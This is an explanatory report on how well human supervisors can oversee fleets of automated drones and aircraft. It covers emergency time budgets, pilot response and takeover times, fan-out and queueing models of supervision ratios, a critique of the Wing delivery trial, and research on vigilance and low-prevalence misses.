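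An aircraft that loses propulsion may fall or come down much more gently, depending on its design. A drone that hovers on four rotors may become uncontrollable when one stops, whereas one with eight may still be able to land. A winged drone can glide. If it moves forward ten metres for every metre it sinks, and flies at 20 metres per second, it takes about a minute to come down from 400 feet and can travel 1.2 kilometres. A supervisor could use that minute to choose a field instead of a road, for example. But fewer landing places remain within reach as the drone descends, so the supervisor has less than the full minute to choose the best one.

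A low battery usually gives the supervisor more time to decide, although wind can take most of it away. Suppose a drone flies at 20 metres per second through the air and is three kilometres from home when its alarm sounds, with 300 seconds of power left. In still air, it needs 150 seconds to get home, which leaves the supervisor 150 to decide. Against a 12-knot headwind, it needs 217 seconds, which leaves 83. Against 22 knots, it needs 345 seconds, so it couldn't get home even if it turned back immediately, and the supervisor would have to find a nearer place to land.

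Worsening weather can give a supervisor minutes or hours to respond, so it should be the kind of emergency best suited to human supervision, provided that something alerts the supervisor to the change. Nothing alerted the Oregon State pilots to the rising wind, and they missed it. A sudden gust may leave only seconds to respond.

### How fast remote pilots answer an alert

Most of the evidence comes from simulators in which pilots expected traffic. Williams, Caddigan and Zingale (2018), in *UAS Pilot Traffic Avoidance Maneuver Preferences, Response Times, and ATC Interaction Decisions*, analysed 1,008 encounters flown by 32 pilots, half of whom had experience with large uncrewed aircraft. Average response times ranged from 16.6 to 20.1 seconds, depending on how much the traffic display helped pilots choose a manoeuvre. Pilots with experience of uncrewed aircraft responded about three seconds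 faster than those without it.

The control station had a larger effect on response time. Pilots took 16.1 seconds at one station and 20.9 at the other, although the faster one had the more complicated interface. Entering commands took longer at the slower station, and its aircraft was also slower, which probably explains part of the difference because the measured time included the wait for the aircraft to start moving. The gap of almost five seconds is still about as long as a fall from 400 feet, so an operator cannot assume that a response time measured at another control station applies to its own.

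In the NASA study, 15 military drone pilots each flew 40-minute sessions with one, three and five simulated Reapers, with six planned conflicts per session. With a single aircraft, they sent their first avoiding command an average of 12 seconds after the alert. Across all sessions, they responded to red alerts in 10 seconds and yellow ones in 18, so they were faster when they knew a conflict was urgent. They lost the required separation in only 3 of 265 conflicts. But when two of a pilot's aircraft were in conflict at once, the pilot took about 30 seconds to respond to the one not on display.

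The 21 seconds in Williams's study of less expected encounters does not look bad compared with these results. Surprise seems to have slowed those pilots only a little as long as the alert made a sound, and removing the sound slowed them a great deal. But Williams's pilots still lost the required separation in 28% of the encounters with a sound and 66% of those without one, compared with about 1% for the NASA pilots. The NASA pilots had far more experience with drones and practised before each session. They also all had guidance on which manoeuvres were safe, while only half of Williams's pilots did. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of surprise, but it is a reason not to treat the 1% as typical.

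None of these pilots was really surprised, either. Williams's participants had practised responding to traffic alerts twice on the same day, whereas a delivery supervisor may not have needed to intervene for weeks.

### A first reaction is not a regained understanding

Researchers often measure a pilot's response only up to the first command, which can make a takeover look complete when it has barely begun. Fern, Rorie and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, divided the response into eight time-stamped stages, from the appearance of the alert to the end of the manoeuvre. Twelve Air Force drone pilots flew four simulated missions of 37 minutes each, with a different traffic display each time. All four displays gave basic information about other aircraft, and two also recommended a manoeuvre and let the pilots test alternatives before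 committing to one.

The pilots began entering a command after 19 seconds on average. They sent their final command after 34 seconds with the advanced displays and 42 with the basic ones. In between, they worked out what to do and sometimes corrected a command they had already sent. The advanced displays made no significant difference to when pilots started, but they cut the time between the first input and the final command from 22 seconds to 13. Measuring only the first input would have missed this improvement.

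The NASA study is consistent with this. Only one of its three losses of separation happened because the pilot was slow. In the other two, the pilot avoided the other aircraft in time but then turned back towards the planned route too soon, having misjudged where the other aircraft would be a little later.

Repeated instructions can also make pilots less likely to follow them. In the simulator trials that Stroeve and colleagues describe, remote pilots obeyed 94% of the first last-resort instructions to turn, but fewer than half from the fourth update onwards. The researchers attributed the drop to the large number of updates. The pilots' quick first response did not reliably predict how they would handle the rest of the encounter.

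How much a supervisor needs to understand before acting depends on the command. If the right command is always "land now", a supervisor may be able to give it safely without understanding much. If the supervisor must choose between landing on a road, landing in a playground and flying on with a failing battery, a quick command given before they understand the situation could be worse than none. Takeover time should therefore end at the first command that helps, which may be the second or third one sent.

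### What carries over from cars and ships

Researchers have far more data on drivers than on pilots. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of people taking back control of automated cars and found that it took them about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers were quicker when the situation was urgent, when they had no phone or tablet in their hands, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Drivers in a real emergency may be slower than those in the experiments, because they usually haven't practiced a takeover that day.

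In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing was wrong. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. These times suggest that the usual figure of two or three seconds measures how fast people can grab the wheel under pressure, and that some would like ten times as long to feel ready. They don't show that the slower drivers would have crashed in an emergency.

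Drivers' reaction times do not transfer to remote supervisors. A driver sits in the vehicle that has the problem, sees the road directly and feels the car move. No radio link delays the picture or the command, and the driver knows which vehicle an alarm refers to. The driver's first reflex is often right, because braking helps in many emergencies. A drone supervisor has none of these advantages. The wide spread of reaction times and the effect of looking away probably do transfer. The safety driver was looking away before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

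Supervising ships looks more like the aircraft supervisor's situation. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence, which is still thin. In a controlled study, Veitch and colleagues (2024) found that operators did worse when supervising three vessels than one. Takeover outcomes also depended on whether operators had 20 seconds or 60, and were worse without decision support. First experiments by Shyshova and colleagues (2024) on highly automated inland vessels suggest that a takeover takes more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. Wróbel and colleagues (2025) surveyed people about conventional merchant ships and estimated that a takeover takes minutes, including the walk to the controls.

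The takeover time of several minutes for ships should not be applied to drones, whose supervisors are already at the desk. A slow takeover at sea may still be fast enough, because Wróbel and colleagues' respondents also put the time available in hazardous situations at several minutes, though with great variation. That reassurance should not be extended to drones either. The inland result is more worrying. It points to about the same 20 seconds as the aviation studies but comes from a quite different kind of vehicle, so the figure is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one control station.

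Ship designers have also worked on giving the operator more time to respond in an emergency. Under a draft code from the International Maritime Organization, an autonomous ship that leaves its safe operating conditions must enter a planned fallback state, alert the operator, and allow a human to override it immediately. Christensen and colleagues built a fallback of this kind for a small vessel. An AI model uses the camera image to choose one cautious manoeuvre from a short list, or holds position, until the operator takes over with a joystick. On 40 harbour scenes, models that answered within ten seconds recognised most of what slower ones did, and the whole sequence worked in a trial on the water.

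A drone can do something similar if it can hover or circle while it waits. This gives the supervisor more time, but it uses battery power and so shortens the remaining flight time. The loss is small if the wait lasts only a few seconds. Waiting doesn't help a drone that can no longer stay in the air.

### Which emergencies a person can catch

The emergencies below are sorted by judgement, for a supervisor who is at the desk with only one aircraft in trouble. A supervisor may occasionally succeed by luck in an emergency labelled "never". The order depends mostly on how long each emergency lasts, but an alarm can move an emergency to a different group.

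| Can a person catch it? | Emergency | Time budget | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Uncontrolled fall from 400 feet | 5 to 8 seconds | The link, the human and the parachute together need longer than the fall lasts |
| Never | Aircraft first detected a quarter of a nautical mile away, closing at 180 knots | 5 seconds, less the time to turn | Only the onboard software can respond in time |
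| Sometimes | Aircraft first detected one nautical mile away, closing at 180 knots | 20 seconds, less the time to turn | A fast pilot may succeed, but an average one is probably too late |
| Sometimes | Aircraft detected miles away, with a silent alert | A minute or more | Whether the supervisor happens to look; 5 of 16 pilots never noticed |
| Sometimes | Loss of propulsion in a drone that can glide | Up to a minute from 400 feet | Whether the supervisor understands soon enough to choose a better landing place |
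| Sometimes | Low battery far from home in a headwind | From nothing to a minute or two | Whether the alarm allows for the wind, and whether a nearer landing place exists |
| Sometimes | Rising wind, reported only as text | Minutes | Whether the supervisor rereads the report |
| Usually | Aircraft detected miles away, with a loud alert and guidance | A minute or more | Pilots who expected traffic nearly always kept their distance |
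| Usually | Low battery with a loud alarm and a large reserve | Several minutes | The choice is simple, and a first mistake leaves time for a correction |
| Usually | Forecast bad weather, with an alarm | Minutes to hours | One command can stop further launches |

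## How each added aircraft divides the supervisor's attention

A supervisor with one aircraft can start on a problem as soon as it appears, but a supervisor with fifty may be busy with another aircraft or may not have looked at the one with the problem for some time. Researchers have tried since the early 2000s to calculate how many vehicles one person can supervise.

### The fan-out estimate

The best-known answer comes from Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who worked on ground robots. They called the number of robots one person can control effectively the *fan-out*. It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level (the neglect time, *NT*) and how long a person needs to bring its performance back up (the interaction time, *IT*).

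Suppose a robot works well for 12 minutes after each visit from its operator, and a visit takes 3 minutes. While the first robot works alone, the operator can visit 12 ÷ 3 = 4 others before the first one needs help again. The operator can therefore look after five robots, or in general

$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

This calculation holds only if each robot needs help exactly when the operator finishes with the previous one, and if the operator knows at once which robot it is.

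Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, applied the formula to aircraft and added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator. They described three kinds of wait. The vehicle waits while the operator works out what is wrong and enters a command, which they counted as part of the interaction time. It waits in a queue if the operator is busy with another vehicle. It also waits if the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise that it needs help, which can last from seconds to minutes. With the last two waits added together as *WT*, the formula becomes

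$$FO = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

If the robots in the example wait an average of three minutes for attention, the fan-out falls from five to three.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the effect of these waits with a simulator in which each operator supervised four highly automated military drones. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and lost awareness was the largest cause of waiting. The reduction was still 36% under "management by exception", where queues should matter less because the software acts on its own and the person steps in only when something is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell intended the new formula to give an upper limit on capacity, and they cited several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

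### A queue at the desk

Fan-out uses averages, so it can't show what happens when two aircraft need help at once. Suppose a supervisor has 100 drones in the air, and each needs attention once every 50 flight hours, for three minutes on average. These figures are invented, but they describe a fairly reliable fleet. Calls arrive at λ = 100 ÷ 50 = 2 an hour, and the supervisor could handle μ = 60 ÷ 3 = 20 an hour. The supervisor is therefore busy ρ = λ/μ = 10% of the time.

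The original fan-out formula gives a limit of 1,001 aircraft for this supervisor, since the neglect time is 3,000 minutes and the interaction time is three minutes, so supervising 100 looks easy by that measure.

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one server who takes calls in order. The calls are independent of each other, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. The mean wait before the supervisor turns to a call is

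$$W_q = \frac{\rho}{\mu - \lambda} = \frac{0.1}{18}\ \text{hours} = 20\ \text{seconds}$$

The 20-second average wait combines two very different cases. The supervisor is free for nine calls in ten and answers them immediately. The other one in ten waits an average of 20 ÷ 0.1 = 200 seconds, which is longer than most of the emergencies in the previous section last.

The wait is longer than the average interaction because a new call is more likely to arrive during a long interaction than a short one. When interaction lengths follow an exponential distribution, the interaction in progress will last another three minutes on average. Calls already in the queue add the remaining 20 seconds. If every interaction took exactly three minutes, both waits would be half as long.

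| Aircraft in flight | Time the supervisor is busy, and chance that a call must wait | Mean wait, all calls | Mean wait, calls that must wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 100 | 10% | 20 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 300 | 30% | 1 minute 17 seconds | 4 minutes 17 seconds |
| 500 | 50% | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 700 | 70% | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 900 | 90% | 27 minutes | 30 minutes |

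In a lightly loaded fleet, adding aircraft affects how often a call has to wait much more than how long it waits. Going from 10 aircraft to 100 makes a wait ten times as likely but only 10% longer. A regulator who cuts the ratio from 1:100 to 1:10 would therefore make waits rare, but an aircraft that did have to wait would still wait about three minutes.

Adding a person helps with both. If two supervisors shared the 100 aircraft and either could take any call, only about one call in 200 would have to wait, and those calls would wait 95 seconds on average. This assumes the supervisors never both take the same call or each leave it to the other, the confusion Hately described to the regulators' panel.

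Sorting the calls by urgency helps even more. If one call in ten is urgent and the supervisor sets everything else aside for it, urgent calls wait less than two seconds on average. But the system has to rank the calls correctly, because the supervisor must know which call is urgent before looking into it. The supervisor also has to remember the drone whose call was interrupted.

The model's weakest assumption is that the calls are independent. A storm or a satellite navigation outage affects many drones at once. If a squall gives 20 of the 100 drones a problem that takes the supervisor three minutes to handle, the last drone waits 57 minutes, even though the supervisor may be busy only 10% of the time over the year. A single command to the whole fleet could deal with all 20 problems at once if it suited all the affected drones.

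The queue model also leaves out Cummings and Mitchell's third kind of wait, the time before the supervisor knows that a drone needs help. If no alarm sounds, the drone may wait much longer than the model counts.

### What happened when researchers added aircraft

Experiments give widely varying estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise, and a common summary of this research is "it depends" (Chancey and Politowicz, 2024). *NASA Study*, the paper that quotes this summary, lists earlier estimates ranging from two aircraft to twelve missiles, along with a Zipline operation with one operator for 24 aircraft.

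NASA's experiment with simulated Reapers provides one of the clearest measurements of a queue. Monk and colleagues found that pilots took about 15 seconds to respond to an aircraft off the display when it had the only conflict. They took 30 seconds when the displayed aircraft was also in conflict, because they usually dealt with that one first.

The number of aircraft had a smaller effect. The average response time rose from 12 seconds with one aircraft to 15 with three, then hardly changed with five. Pilots almost always kept their distance from other traffic, but they fell behind on their other tasks. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average reply to a chat message took 44 seconds with one aircraft and 81 with five. Pilots were supposed to circle a place for four or five minutes, but they overstayed by an average of 16 seconds with one aircraft and three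 and a half minutes with five. Their summed workload ratings rose from 32 with one aircraft to 66 with three and 76 with five. One pilot called five aircraft "definitely the workload max".

Pilots who are short of time seem to protect the most important task and let others slip, as a good supervisor should. A measure of safety can therefore look unchanged while the supervisor is running out of spare attention.

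The drop in awareness was more obvious in *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of building inspection. Six experienced drone pilots used a mixed-reality headset to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones, in an order that varied between pilots. Three times in each seven-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display, and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped working automatically and why.

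With five drones, pilots scored 0.88 out of 1 on perceiving the drones' status. Their score fell to 0.59 with ten drones and was 0.63 with fifteen. Their workload ratings rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 on a ten-point scale. Several pilots stopped trying to follow each drone and waited for alerts. A licensed pilot said that in the real world "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it", and that fifteen was only for a simulator.

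Six pilots are too few to establish an exact limit, and the scores for 10 and 15 drones are too close together and too variable to rank. These drones also needed far more help than a delivery drone should, including manual flying when they lost their satellite position. Still, scores fell substantially between 5 and 10 drones, even with an interface that Xu and colleagues had designed for supervising a fleet.

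Researchers at NASA's Langley centre and the Florida Institute of Technology reached a similar range by a weaker method. They flew five drones at once at Langley, with each supervisor watching only one, then ran simulations in which supervisors watched several. Operators who were shown still pictures of a display with ten vehicles instead of four expected it to significantly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. According to Aerospace America, the researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new interface.

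Nobody measured how a supervisor performed with ten aircraft in this part of the work. A consultant who heard the presentation in January 2026 still concluded that more than four aircraft would be a problem, and called this the first practical indication of what the ratio should be. By July, Aerospace America was describing the result as a finding that more than four could overwhelm one person. The operators' worries deserve attention because they know the work, but they were reacting to a picture of an interface designed for fewer aircraft. Michael Politowicz, one of the NASA researchers, said more cautiously that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

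Wisk (2026), a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no cockpit, announced in July that a four-day simulation with NASA had provided evidence that one person can feasibly supervise three aircraft. Wisk's supervisors in Mountain View handled flights between two Bay Area airports about 65 kilometres apart and talked to air traffic controllers in a NASA simulator. Some scenarios included a missed approach and a diversion, and a supervisor sometimes faced more than one emergency at once.

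The researchers recorded how quickly supervisors answered controllers, how long tasks took, and supervisors' workload and awareness, but Wisk's announcement gives no figures for these measures. The company declined to tell Aerospace America how many flights it had simulated. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* describes the simulation as an evaluation of whether one person could do the job, which is a safer description than Wisk's word "proving". The simulation is evidence that the arrangement can be tried with controllers using their existing procedures, but how often the supervisors fell behind is unknown.

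The Oregon State trials with Wing's pilots tested by far the largest fleets. Adams and colleagues aimed for 25–30 drones in the lighter shifts and 80–100 in the heavier ones, but the actual averages were about 29 and 76. The pilots wore sensors that recorded signals including heart rate, breathing, pupils and muscle activity. The researchers used these readings to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more means overload. Average workload was about 29 in both the lighter and the heavier shifts. The pilots rated their own workload slightly lower in the heavier shifts.

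| Study | Aircraft per person | Did problems increase with the fleet? | Effort | Awareness of individual aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rorie and colleagues | 1, 3, 5 | No, six conflicts per session | More than doubled | Slower replies to questions about the aircraft |
| Xu and colleagues | 5, 10, 15 | Yes | Rose | Fell sharply between 5 and 10 |
| Aerospace America on Langley | 4, and still pictures of 10 | Not tested at 10 | Operators expected trouble | Not measured at 10 |
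| Wisk | 3 | Only one ratio | Measured, no figures given | Measured, no figures given |
| Adams and colleagues | About 29, about 76 | No, the same number of events | No significant overall change | Not measured |

### Has Wing's trial debunked the theory?

Adams and colleagues conclude that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make a pilot perform worse. Their criticism of the older research is fair. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report for the FAA by a university research alliance, with Adams as first author, reviewed about 100 papers. The studies involved groups of 2 to 20 vehicles, and none used real vehicles on missions like those companies now plan. Many relied on self-reported workload. The trial by Adams and colleagues improves on this research by testing working delivery pilots on their normal interface with dozens of drones.

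However, only seven pilots took part, and the researchers excluded one whose simulator had the wrong settings. The fleet in the heavier shifts also averaged 90 drones in the first week and 62 in the second, and the researchers could not find out why. These problems probably matter less than they seem to, because the average workload scores were almost identical and a few more pilots would be unlikely to reveal a large difference.

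The order of the shifts is harder to excuse, because every pilot flew the heavier shift second, after an hour of practice on the lighter one. Many said the beginning of the first shift was harder because they didn't know what to expect. In the lighter shifts, four of the six pilots had not paused the service when the researchers asked about it two minutes after the weather changed. In the heavier shifts, with more than twice as many drones in the air, only one of those four gave a wrong answer again. The extra drones presumably didn't cause this improvement. Adams and colleagues attribute it to learning, which could equally have hidden a rise in workload.

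A more basic problem is that both shifts had the same number of events, however many drones were flying, and the pilots knew such events from their ordinary work. No drone had a fault that needed the pilot, and the researchers left out the "land now" command because pilots use it so rarely. The trial therefore measured the effect of adding drones that needed nothing from the pilot. In a real fleet with a constant fault rate per drone, 76 drones would produce about 2.6 times as many faults as 29.

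Fan-out theory predicts the same result. If a drone needs no attention for the whole hour, its neglect time is long and its interaction time is close to zero, so one person can supervise a great many. Adams and colleagues describe the traditional theory as one from the early 2010s about ground robots, but Cummings and Mitchell were testing it on highly automated aircraft by 2008, and an idle aircraft is not a burden under either version of their formula. The Wing trial is good evidence against the cruder belief that every extra aircraft adds work regardless of how well it flies itself.

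That belief is not a straw man. The standard modelling tool that Adams and colleagues used adds the same workload for each new aircraft. They replaced this with a logarithmic rule, under which each new aircraft adds less than the one before:

$$w = a(1 + 0.5 \ln n)$$

Here *w* is the workload, *a* is the workload from one aircraft and *n* is the number of aircraft. The researchers' own rule is gentler, but it also overestimated these pilots' workload. It predicted that the heavier shifts would be 18% harder than the lighter ones, and that both would overload the pilots. The measured workload was about a third of the prediction and did not rise on the heavier shifts.

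### Why moderate workload does not show awareness

A supervisor can keep their workload constant as the fleet grows by paying less attention to each aircraft. A supervisor who follows 30 aircraft closely may therefore look as busy as one who has 90 and no longer follows any of them.

The eye-tracking data suggest that something like this happened. Each pilot's eyes rested on Wing's delivery interface for about 11 minutes per hour in the lighter shifts and under 10 in the heavier ones. Dividing by the average number of drones in the air gives about 24 seconds per drone each hour in the lighter shifts and under 8 in the heavier ones. The calculation is rough, because one glance can take in several drones and the tracker did not capture everything. But the attention available for each drone fell by about two-thirds, and the workload score did not reflect this. The pilots also clicked, zoomed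 and looked things up 22% less often when there were more drones.

Adams and colleagues did test awareness, and pilots answered over 92% of the questions correctly. Researchers usually divide awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and predicting what comes next. The trial had no questions at the first level. For the other questions, pilots had to say which aircraft in the outer ring of the traffic display seemed most erratic, and whether they expected the status or operability of the delivery system to change in the next few minutes. None of the questions required them to know where any particular Wing drone was or whether it was healthy.

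The questions were also easy to get right. In four of the six blocks, the researchers accepted the name of any crewed aircraft on the display. "No" was the right answer to all ten questions about the system's status before the weather block. A pilot could therefore have scored at least 14 out of 18, or 78%, without following the situation, by naming any crewed aircraft in those four blocks and answering "no" to every status question. The actual scores were higher, but much of the 92% reflects how the test was built.

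In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored ground vehicles and drones using signals they could see, feel, or both. Adding touch signals raised their self-rated awareness without raising their workload, which suggests that workload and awareness scores are poor substitutes for each other.

More information does not guarantee awareness either. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which several drones displayed the reasons for their actions. When events happened at the same time, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The researchers then changed the display to give a full explanation only when the drone's software was unsure of its decision.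 This is sensible, but it depends on the software detecting when its decisions might be wrong.

Chancey and Politowicz planned a direct test of awareness for NASA Langley, using recordings of two or four air taxis. They would stop the recording and ask the supervisor where each aircraft was, how high it was flying and which way it was heading. They also planned to interrupt people with a memory task, because a supervisor who is sorting out one aircraft has stopped watching the others. They expected awareness to fall as the number of aircraft rose. Hardly anyone could pass such a test with 76 drones, though Wing would probably argue that supervisors don't need to.

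### What matters besides the number

Wing could reasonably reply that the supervisor doesn't need to know where drone 43 is at every moment if the software flies every drone safely and reliably calls the supervisor when it can't. Adams and colleagues similarly argue that the ratio of aircraft to pilots is unlikely to be the main influence on a pilot who supervises highly automated aircraft. They expect the nature of the task, and what the pilot must perceive and think about, to matter more. They planned a second phase that would vary factors such as the size of the area and the diversity of its geography.

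Their first phase hints at this. In the lighter shifts, pilots whose drones flew from 24 launch sites used the displays almost twice as often as pilots with about the same number of drones flying from 10. But each group had only three pilots, and individuals ranged from 83 to 548 interactions in a shift, so differences between people may explain the gap. In the heavier shifts, two crewed aircraft were on the display together, far apart on the map. Pilots looked around more than they had with a single crewed aircraft, and Adams and colleagues attribute this to the distance rather than to the number of drones. In the NASA experiment with Reapers, too, the type of conflict affected response times more than the number of aircraft did.

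Communication is another likely influence, and the Wing trial involved almost none. Pilots had a chat window but didn't have to answer messages, and they didn't talk to launch-site staff, which they would do on a normal shift. Wisk's supervisors, by contrast, had to talk to air traffic control about each of their aircraft.

The argument for looking beyond the ratio is therefore mostly right for comparisons between different operations, because supervising three aircraft can be harder than supervising 100. Suppose each of three air taxis needs a one-minute exchange with a controller every ten minutes. Their supervisor is busy about 30% of the time, three times as much as the supervisor of the 100 delivery drones in the queueing example.

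But within a single operation, the number of aircraft does matter. If a company doubles the fleet under one supervisor without making the drones more reliable or the calls shorter, the calls per hour double, and so does the chance that the supervisor will be busy when a drone is in trouble. The number of aircraft stops mattering only if they never need the supervisor, in which case the supervisor isn't contributing to their safety.

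## Watching for failures that almost never come

Most fleets need their supervisors, but very rarely. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft has one serious anomaly, meaning a fault its software can't resolve, in every 10,000 flight hours. A supervisor of 20 aircraft covers 20 flight hours every hour, so an anomaly comes up about once in 500 hours on watch, or about twelve working weeks. If anomalies are independent, about 1.6% of eight-hour shifts will include one, and one supervisor in eight will go six months without seeing any.

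A supervisor sees anomalies more often when overseeing more aircraft. The average wait between anomalies would be 250 working weeks with one aircraft and two and a half with 100. This is an argument for higher ratios, since a supervisor who sees an anomaly every few weeks gets some practice. But even with 100 aircraft, more than nine shifts in ten would pass without an anomaly, and the supervisor would have 100 aircraft to check instead of 20.

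### The clock test

According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a clock face and report its occasional double steps. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* describes sessions of more than two hours, in which even highly motivated people could not stay highly attentive.

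Mackworth published the results in 1948. People detected fewer signals after the first half hour, whether they were watching or listening. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals during a watch the *vigilance decrement*. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. They note that Mackworth reduced or removed the decline by interrupting people with a telephone call, giving them a half-hour break, or telling them how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

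### Failing to see and being reluctant to report

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from ordinary events, or may have begun to demand stronger evidence before reporting anything. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. It treats each event as giving the watcher some amount of evidence, which varies randomly, with signals giving more on average than ordinary events. The watcher reports a signal when the evidence passes a threshold, known as the *criterion*. If the evidence follows a normal distribution, then

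$$P(\text{hit}) = \Phi(d' - k), \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \Phi(-k)$$

Here *d′* is the watcher's sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average evidence from a signal and the average from an ordinary event. The threshold *k* is measured from the ordinary-event average, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The numbers below are invented.

| Watcher | *d′* | *k* | Signals reported | Ordinary events reported as signals |
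|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 3 | 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| Later, if more reluctant to report | 3 | 2.5 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Later, if less sensitive | 2.5 | 2 | 69% | 2.3% |

A supervisor may miss a failing motor because they can't distinguish it from a healthy one, or because they see the odd reading and decide that it is probably nothing. Both can produce the same number of missed failures, so researchers can't separate them by counting only detections. *Beyond detection rate* criticises much of the research for this reason. The difference matters to an employer because the first supervisor needs a better display, while the second may need to know that a mistaken intervention will be forgiven.

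Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decline since 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed it to reluctance to report signals, while J. Mackworth and Taylor attributed it to lower sensitivity. In the late 1970s, Parasuraman concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came in quick succession and the watcher had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell across a much wider range of tasks.

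Some of those falls may be artefacts. If a watcher already raises almost no false alarms, growing reluctance to report a failure lowers only the detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility is that people sometimes stop paying attention altogether. When researchers reanalysed one large set of results and allowed for such lapses, the evidence for lower sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate still think it would be wrong to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every task, and they expect several causes to operate at once.

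Events reach a delivery supervisor at a low rate, so on this evidence reluctance and lapses seem more likely than a loss of sensitivity. Neither would show up in an eyesight test or an exam about the display.

### The low-prevalence effect

The double step of Mackworth's pointer lasted only a moment, whereas a fault on a supervisor's screen may stay there until someone deals with it. The work of airport screeners and radiologists is closer to the supervisor's in this respect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that they search images that stay in view until they choose to move on.

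People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which researchers call the *low-prevalence effect*. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Training alone evidently doesn't remove the effect, since later studies found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for road hazards, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports.

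People miss targets more often when targets are rare. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that earlier research attributes this mainly to people demanding more evidence before they report a rare target. People may also give up each search sooner. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute the misses mainly to mind wandering, based on a study of 60 members of the public who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of images. Both explanations could be partly right, and both apply to a supervisor who has seen nothing wrong for weeks.

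Feedback can help or hurt. Mackworth's participants did better when they learned their results, but several of the search studies that Caruso and colleagues review found the low-prevalence effect only when people learned after each image whether they had been right. A likely reason is that most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there. Feedback that exaggerated people's misses instead made them too ready to report a target. Drone supervisors mostly get the same unhelpful confirmation that nothing was wrong, since each safe landing shows that there was no need to worry about that drone.

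### Long, quiet shifts with several vehicles

The clock test and the search studies each isolate one task, but a supervisor has several. The experiment closest to a quiet shift at a drone desk took place at MIT. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) and *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) describe four-hour sessions in which each person supervised several simulated vehicles searching for targets. In Hart's account, each of the 30 participants had four vehicles, which took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour. The software prompted them for a decision every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants sat three to a room and could use their phones, read, eat, browse the internet or talk to each other.

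The required work took less than 2% of participants' time. They spent 44% of the session distracted, meaning they weren't looking at the interface, and only 34% giving it their full attention. Full attention declined over the first three hours, and one participant slept for nearly half an hour.

People also made work for themselves, staying busy for an average of 11% of the session, about six times as much as the mission required, whichever interval they had been given. Those who did more found and destroyed targets faster, but their repeated interruptions made the software worse at tracking targets. Busywork may keep a supervisor awake, but it can interfere with automation that was working well.

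Distracted participants could still perform well. The best performer gave the task full attention 75% of the time, but the second-best scored almost as well despite spending two hours arguing about politics with a neighbour, while looking back at the screen about 42 times an hour. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching their attention efficiently.

Forty-two glances an hour is about one every 86 seconds. If they were evenly spaced and a fault appeared at a random moment, the next glance would come 43 seconds later on average. A supervisor who looked this often would usually catch a low battery in time, but not an approaching helicopter that left 20 seconds to respond.

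In MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, Cummings describes this kind of supervision as "babysitting the automation". The group then tried to induce the second-best performer's habit. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues gave nine MIT students two four-hour sessions, one with chimes that prompted them to look at the screen. The chimes brought no overall benefit, and some students were confused about why they were being prompted when they were already paying attention. The chimes may have helped the most distracted student, but one person's result is very weak evidence.

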